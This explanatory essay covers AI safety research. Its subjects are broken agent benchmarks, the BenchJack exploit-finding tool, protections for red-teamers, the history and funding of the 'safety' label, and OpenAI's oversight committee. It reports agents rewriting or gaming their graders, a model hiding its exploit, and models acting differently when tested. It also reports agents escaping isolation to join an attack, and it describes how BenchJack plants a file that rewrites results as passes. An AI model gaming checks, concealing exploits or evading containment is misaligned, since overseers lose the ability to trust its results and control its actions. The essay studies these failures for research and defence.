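Daniel Kang's group at Illinois came to the problem from computer security. In *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), the group gave agents 15 real software flaws that were public but that many users might not have fixed yet. An agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of them when it had the public description of the flaw and 7% when it didn't. The 87% figure applies to attackers who read security bulletins, and the 7% figure to attackers looking for flaws on their own. Because the test had only 15 flaws, each one changes the result by almost seven points. Berkeley's CyberGym has since tested agents on far more flaws.

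Kang's group then examined the tests themselves. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, Kang describes a 43-item checklist for agent benchmarks. It covers whether each task is possible and free of shortcuts, whether a passing result means the agent succeeded, and whether the designers disclose weaknesses they can't fix. Seven of ten popular benchmarks contained shortcuts or impossible tasks. WebArena tests agents on simulated websites and uses a language model to grade some answers. That model couldn't reliably tell that 45 + 8 is not 63.

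The group's slides, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, list more faults. In τ-bench, a customer service test, an agent could pass some tasks by doing nothing and others by listing every possible answer. In SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming work, an agent could change the tests that graded it. OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer, had outdated solutions, so a correct answer could count as wrong. Some of these faults raise scores and others lower them, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct a published result.

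### Passing without doing the work

An agent can also exploit such faults deliberately. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real bugs in open-source software, but it got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the projects' histories. METR, which tests AI models, found that two models from 2025 gamed the scoring in more than 30% of its runs.

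*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a program that a Berkeley team including Song built to find weaknesses in benchmarks before any model does. A coding agent first works out how a benchmark runs its tasks and awards points. It then looks for eight common kinds of flaw, and finally writes and improves an exploit that earns points without doing the tasks. The exploit has to go through the benchmark's normal entry point and can use only information and actions available to a model during the test.

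BenchJack got nearly perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks, and it reported 219 flaws. On SWE-bench, it needed only nine lines of code. The agent's work and the tests that grade it run in the same place, so the agent can leave a file there that the testing software loads automatically and that rewrites every result as a pass. Most of the other successful exploits also relied on the lack of a barrier between the agent and the grader, or on a grader that accepts results the agent can change.

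Nearly every first repair to the benchmarks stopped the original exploit, but BenchJack often found another, and only four of the repairs cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. Three rounds of repairs brought the share below 10% on those four benchmarks, which were better designed, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. The other benchmarks need a redesign that separates the agent from the grader.

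These results mean that a high score alone can't show whether an agent did the work, so someone has to check the logs, as the Princeton team did. Even that may fail, since Anthropic has documented a model that deleted its exploit after using it. The results don't mean that published scores are fraudulent, because BenchJack was searching for exploits with access to the benchmark's code, which is a different task from trying to fix a bug.

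Models' ability to detect tests limits every suite in this section, however good its graders are. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that a good safety score may partly reflect how a model behaves when it detects signs of a test.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor raised a more basic objection in their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. They argued that whether a text is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. For example, a request for a polite email inviting staff to review a document could come from a manager, or from a thief who will add a dangerous link afterwards. The model would be useless if it refused every such request, and nothing in the email itself would show that writing it was wrong. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email filters. They also think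 testers should study what attackers can do with a model that they couldn't already do without it. They later developed their wider view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*.

The results from DTap partly support them. GPT-5.2 carried out 58.8% of malicious users' attacks in OpenAI's framework and 38.6% in OpenClaw, so a score for the model alone would not have predicted how either product behaved. But the model mattered too. In OpenClaw, outsiders' attacks succeeded 35.6% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 17.7% with GPT-5.5. The phishing example also applies less well to requests that are dangerous in almost any context, such as detailed help with a biological weapon. The argument is strongest against treating a model's score as proof that everything built on it is safe.

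### Protecting outside testers

If safety depends on the whole product, outsiders need to test products that companies control. Many companies' terms of service forbid testing methods such as jailbreaks, and researchers who break the terms could lose their accounts or be sued. In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, proposed a remedy. Its co-authors included Kapoor, Narayanan, Kang, Robey and Princeton's Peter Henderson.

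Under the proposal, companies would promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report their findings responsibly. They would also promise not to suspend these people's accounts, or at least to give them a fair way to appeal, because legal protection is little use to a researcher who can no longer log in. Companies reasonably worry that criminals would claim to be researchers, so independent parties such as universities would vet applicants, and people would be judged by whether they followed the rules on disclosure.

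*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by many of the same people, focuses on what happens after someone finds a flaw. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, programmes at each company that accept reports about safety as well as security, and a shared centre that passes reports to everyone affected. The centre would help because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and a report to one company doesn't warn the others.

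Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI was the first, changing its terms after it saw a draft of the 2024 proposal. Huang and colleagues also list a network of outside experts who test OpenAI's models and a programme at Anthropic that pays people who find ways around its safeguards. Both programmes let outsiders test the models, but the company sets the rules and scope. The US government refused a related request in October 2024. Researchers had sought an exemption from copyright law's ban on bypassing digital locks so they could study bias and other problems in generative AI. The Copyright Office reasoned that their main obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which an exemption would not have changed.

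## How robustness research came to be called AI safety

Many of the academics who asked companies for that protection now work under the heading of AI safety. Ten years earlier, they would have applied for grants in computer security or machine learning. Their methods have changed much less than the name. Matt Fredrikson, one of the professors behind the 2023 suffix attack, was fooling image classifiers in 2020, and according to Carnegie Mellon University, his team used similar methods on chatbots. The field had changed its name before. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, quotes Zico Kolter on his student days in the early 2000s, when people said "machine learning" "because no one wanted to use the term AI", which had a reputation for overpromising.

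### Federal money before ChatGPT

Through the 2010s, federal agencies usually used the word "trustworthy" for this kind of research. NSF paid for much of its computer security research through a programme called Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace. In 2018 that programme funded a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, led by Penn State, to study how attackers could exploit machine learning. David Wagner and Dawn Song at Berkeley, Somesh Jha at Wisconsin and David Evans at Virginia took part.

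DARPA, the military's research agency, preferred to speak of deception, and in 2019 it launched a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception). Carlini and Wagner had by then spent two years breaking published defences. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) quotes the agency's view that the field was "increasingly pessimistic" because effective defences looked much harder to develop than new attacks. In *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA asked for theory, algorithms and evaluation methods that would make machine learning more robust to adversarial attacks. The University of Maryland received $3.1 million from the programme. Herd's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks* reports that Tom Goldstein and his colleagues wanted defences that worked in practice and came with a proof that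 certain attacks could not beat them.

By December 2021 the programme had started using the word "safety". When DARPA (2021) released GARD's testing tools to outside researchers, it said that it wanted to get ahead of a "safety challenge". It used the word in the engineering sense, and one of its examples was an attack that disrupts a self-driving car.

### Robustness becomes a branch of safety

"AI safety" already had a history. CoRe Safe AI, Carnegie Mellon's centre for theoretical work, divides the early research into practical and theoretical. The practical research dealt with problems such as keeping the first self-driving cars from crashing. The theoretical research tried to anticipate systems that did not exist yet, using abstract ideas such as agents that seek power to achieve their objectives.

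*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané, brought robustness research and AI safety closer together. It dealt with accidents, meaning unintended harm caused by how people design or train a system. Its running example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid vases, or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. The robot might also need more human feedback than people have time to give, try something dangerous while learning, or use habits learned in an office that cause harm on a factory floor. The six wrote that people could discuss such accidents usefully without invoking extreme scenarios, which made the subject easier for ordinary machine learning researchers to take up.

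Their list included robustness only in the last of those senses, meaning how a system behaves in surroundings that differ from those it was trained in. They treated security against attackers, like privacy and fairness, as a related question that other researchers were working on.

Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) changed what counted as AI safety research. Dan Hendrycks, then at Berkeley, wrote it with Nicholas Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt. They divided the field into four branches: robustness, monitoring, alignment (giving a system the right goals) and the wider hazards around a system's use, such as weak cybersecurity. Robustness now covered attacks as well as rare events, so Carlini's work on adversarial examples counted as safety research.

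The four also had a substantive reason for the change of label. Developers often train one model against the scores of another, and the trained model will find inputs that the scoring model misjudges. This is what an attacker does to an image classifier, except that nobody instructed the model to do it. A grader that adversarial examples can fool is therefore a safety problem even without a human attacker. The agents that recently passed benchmarks by exploiting the software that graded them did the same thing, which makes this the best intellectual argument for the change. The argument applies less well to stickers on stop signs, where the attacker is a person.

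### New money, and ChatGPT

In February 2023 NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited universities to compete for $20 million, in partnership with the charitable funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call listed robustness first among its notions of safety. It also mentioned methods for reverse-engineering models' internal logic, and a worry from the theoretical side of the field about systems that are good at pursuing the wrong objective.

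The federal programme with "safe" in its name excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which was GARD's whole subject. NSF already funded security research elsewhere, so the exclusion may have been a division of labour rather than a view about what safety means. Still, it shows that two years after *Unsolved Problems* the new boundary of AI safety was not official.

Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. A forum post, *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, described the call as funding for empirical AI safety research and said it had taken a year to negotiate. If so, the talks began months before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so ChatGPT can't have prompted them.

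NSF later announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million. Penn, Illinois and Berkeley were each involved in two, and Harvard, Princeton, Michigan and Wisconsin also took part. Only two projects were clearly about generative AI. One, at Harvard, was on the theory of its near-term and long-term safety, and the other, at UCLA and Illinois, was on checking what such systems produce. Most of the others dealt with robots, vehicles, power systems or learning by trial and error. A funder worried about advanced AI had helped to pay for work that would have fitted a call for control engineering proposals. That doesn't make the grants a bad investment, but they changed what the research was called more than its content.

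Computing power was another incentive. Hendrycks went on to direct the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco non-profit whose staff worked on the suffix attack and the circuit-breaker defence. The Center offered academics free time on its computing cluster for work it counted as safety research, which gave labs that couldn't afford enough processors a good reason to describe robustness projects in safety terms.

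ChatGPT did more than any grant to bring researchers who studied adversarial attacks into AI safety. Millions of people used it, and it had a safeguard that the researchers' old methods could break. Kolter had worked on adversarial attacks for years. In a December 2023 talk, he said he had thought he was done with the subject, but "just when you think you're out, they pull you back in". FAR.AI hosts the transcript, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Kolter, 2023).

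Kolter spent part of the talk on whether anyone should care that safeguards can be broken. He thought it equally reasonable to say that breakable safeguards would matter a great deal in far more capable models and that a chatbot's instructions for hotwiring a car don't matter much when anyone can find better ones online. He argued that the problem mattered because developers were building language models into larger systems that read text from strangers, and a model treats such text much as a computer treats a program it has been told to run. This was a computer security argument made to people interested in alignment, and by then the two groups were studying the same failures. Days earlier, Meta had released a model that labels content as safe or unsafe, and on the day of its release Kolter's group found a string that made it label anything safe.

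The US government also adopted the term. In February 2024 the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations as members. Its work included guidelines for red-teaming and watermarking, techniques that university labs had developed as security and trustworthiness research.

In 2025 the new administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications, reported that the centre, DARPA and NSF planned a university programme called AI Forge for summer 2026. The programme would fund work on interpretability, control and robustness to attack, with awards of $750,000 to $3 million.

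David Bau's two arguments for Northeastern's shared research service show researchers adjusting to the same change. In his memo of July 2024, Bau wrote that the service would fill "a critical gap in current AI safety approaches". He argued that most safety work tests for problems people can already foresee, while a community able to look inside models could respond to the ones they can't. In March 2025, Bau and colleagues sent the government a paper that opens with the sentence "Dominance in AI will come from achieving interpretability." They compared interpretability to biochemistry, which let drug companies understand medicines instead of guessing at them, and did not use the word "safety". Both documents make the same technical proposal. Researchers have to address the people who can fund them, and neither argument is insincere, but a label chosen this way is a poor guide to a lab's daily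 work.

### Companies and board seats

Some of the professors also founded organisations that sell or provide safety work:

| Organisation | Founders from universities | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Kolter, Fredrikson and Andy Zou (Carnegie Mellon) | Attacks and protects AI models for clients, runs public contests |
| Virtue AI | Bo Li (Illinois), Dawn Song (Berkeley) and two Stanford professors | Security for models and agents |
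| Robust Intelligence | Yaron Singer (Harvard) | Tested models and blocked attacks on them; Cisco bought it in 2024 |
| Transluce | Steinhardt (Berkeley), Sarah Schwettmann (MIT) | Non-profit that builds tools for understanding models and audits them |

Transluce contracts with AI companies and governments, according to the contributor notes in the 2025 paper by Bau and colleagues. Conflicts of interest arise when a professor who publishes an attack owns part of a company that sells protection against it, or when a lab that ranks models has some of their developers as clients. Virtue AI helped fund the agent tests from Li's group, in which commercial products did badly.

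The usual reply is that outsiders can't do the work without access, as Kolter's 2023 talk illustrates. He gave a rough figure for how much text companies train on, but said he didn't know the real one because he didn't work there. He also couldn't say why his attack carried over from open models to closed ones, though he suspected the training data, which he couldn't see. He joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

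Earlier that year, OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee, whose members included its chief executive, Sam Altman, to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). In September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Kolter, and Altman left it. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to approve the company's restructuring in October 2025, made the arrangement a formal commitment. Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI and can attend all of the company's board meetings, though he is not a member of the company's board. The committee can require safeguards and hold back a release until they are in place.

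In November 2025 O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever done so. He declined to answer, citing confidentiality. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back.

That testimony appears in Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring. They found the testimony encouraging but had doubts about the committee's resources. Its members work part-time, and the critics found no public evidence that they have their own staff. The July 2026 hack made this issue urgent. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Engineers had noticed suspicious activity weeks earlier,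 but the critics don't know whether anyone told the committee.

The committee's part in the pause that followed is just as unclear. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new rules under which monitoring software must raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must stop the training run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Internal safety, security and research teams hold these powers. Not For Private Gain also describes the pause as the company's action, taken as a forthcoming model neared a critical level of hacking ability, and reports that the largest training run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the hack.

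By the time of a second pause, in late September, Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 paper, had joined the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to make the risk acceptable, and he asked people to judge companies by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

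His standard is a fair one for the whole arrangement. The argument from access is strong, since no outsider could have delayed a release. But an insider's knowledge helps the public only if he may share it, and the public learned only through a court case that the committee had used its power. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026, made a related complaint to Kolter's committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside experts. They acknowledged that there were other accounts of the events.

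### Testing the label

Richard Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues looked for a way to tell safety research from general progress in *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper. They took dozens of language models and boiled each one's results on standard ability tests down to a single capability score. They then checked whether the models' ranking on a safety test matched their ranking on capability. A common measure of the match is

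ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability. If they rank 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 on a safety test, ρ is 0.9, and the test tells us little that we didn't know from capability. If they rank 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, ρ is −0.3, and the test measures something else.

Scores on many safety tests turned out to correlate closely with models' general capability and with the amount of computing used to train them. A company could therefore train a bigger model, get higher safety scores and announce progress in safety without having done any safety research. Ren and colleagues propose reserving the label "safety" for goals that can be separated from general capability.

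This test is useful, but a high correlation doesn't prove that a safety score is meaningless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses really is safer. It shows that the problem may shrink without special effort. By this test, much of the university work counts as safety research. Certified training makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures, so it can't be capability research under another name. The organisers of the 2025 contest in attacking agents found little connection between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks. Broad test suites are more doubtful, because a single average can mix scores that track capability with scores that don't.

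In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh surveyed mostly peer-reviewed research on AI safety and found a great deal of work on practical problems with existing systems, including adversarial robustness and interpretability. They argue that equating AI safety with preventing human extinction drives away researchers who approach safety in other ways, misleads the public about the field, and makes people who doubt predictions of extinction suspicious of safety measures in general.

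Their review is good evidence of how people use the word, but it can't settle how they should use it, because a label this broad is also easier to abuse. One of the two papers would apply the label to anybody working on a real hazard, while the other would first take into account whether ordinary progress is about to fix the hazard.

### Objections to the frame

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because businesses and institutions adapt slowly. They think the delay between new abilities in a lab and their wide use gives people time to respond. They doubt that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is a coherent idea. They would make society better at absorbing accidents and attacks rather than try to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands, and they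 would keep control of AI by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access.

The events of 2026 offer evidence both for and against the Princeton view. Slow adoption gave no protection against the July hack, which began inside the developer's own testing environment. Fast progress in the lab can evidently do damage before the technology is adopted. But the failures that let the agents out look familiar to anyone in computer security. Not For Private Gain notes that the software that reads models' written reasoning was not running on those tests, and that OpenAI restarted the tests three days after agents had crashed a server. Korbak and his colleagues reject the Princeton view. They told the committee, "AI is not a normal technology, and OpenAI is not a normal company."

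UW News' *Q&A* (2026), published on 16 September, collected five University of Washington researchers' reactions to the hacks. Franziska Roesner, who works on security, found them somewhat alarming because companies were running complicated systems without standard safeguards and audits. She said security experts were not surprised and others had sensationalised the result as AI risk. Noah Smith complained that "we don't know enough about the cage the beast was in", since the danger depends on the tools and permissions the agents had. Ryan Calo was suspicious of the timing but thought the behaviour concerning. Chirag Shah half agreed both with critics who say the big labs use such scares to distract people from present harms and with those who warn about security threats, and he saw no contradiction between the two views. Aylin Caliskan said people should expect unforeseen exploits by default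 when such a system can act on other complex systems.

None of the five denied the danger. Roesner's point is that if these are security failures, they belong to a profession that already has remedies for them, and the word "safety" can make familiar negligence look like a new threat. This argument is persuasive about the missing safeguards, but it explains less well why agents with separate tasks began to cooperate, which ordinary software does not do unless someone programs it to.

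CoRe Safe AI has the opposite worry, that practical research will crowd out questions about future systems. It welcomes experiments on current models and wants theorists to learn from them. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds the centre. Its director, Vincent Conitzer, also questions his own side's work. One of his discussion questions in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* is whether researchers move too easily between theories of an abstract superintelligence and today's language models.

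The slides also describe a 2026 result by Ida Mattsson, Conitzer and colleagues that applies to both. Suppose one person asks an assistant how to upset a co-worker, and another says that a co-worker is planning to upset her and asks which tactics to expect. The two need much the same information, and the first can send the second's message. Mattsson and colleagues prove that an assistant can't do all of the following at once: help well-meaning people as much as possible, help ill-meaning people less than that, and give advice that doesn't depend on who receives it.

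This formalizes Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the phishing email, which either a manager or a thief might request. A developer who won't accept a less helpful assistant has to let its answers depend on who is asking. But a model that can judge who it is talking to may also be able to tell when it is talking to a tester, and safety scores are hardest to trust for models that can do this.
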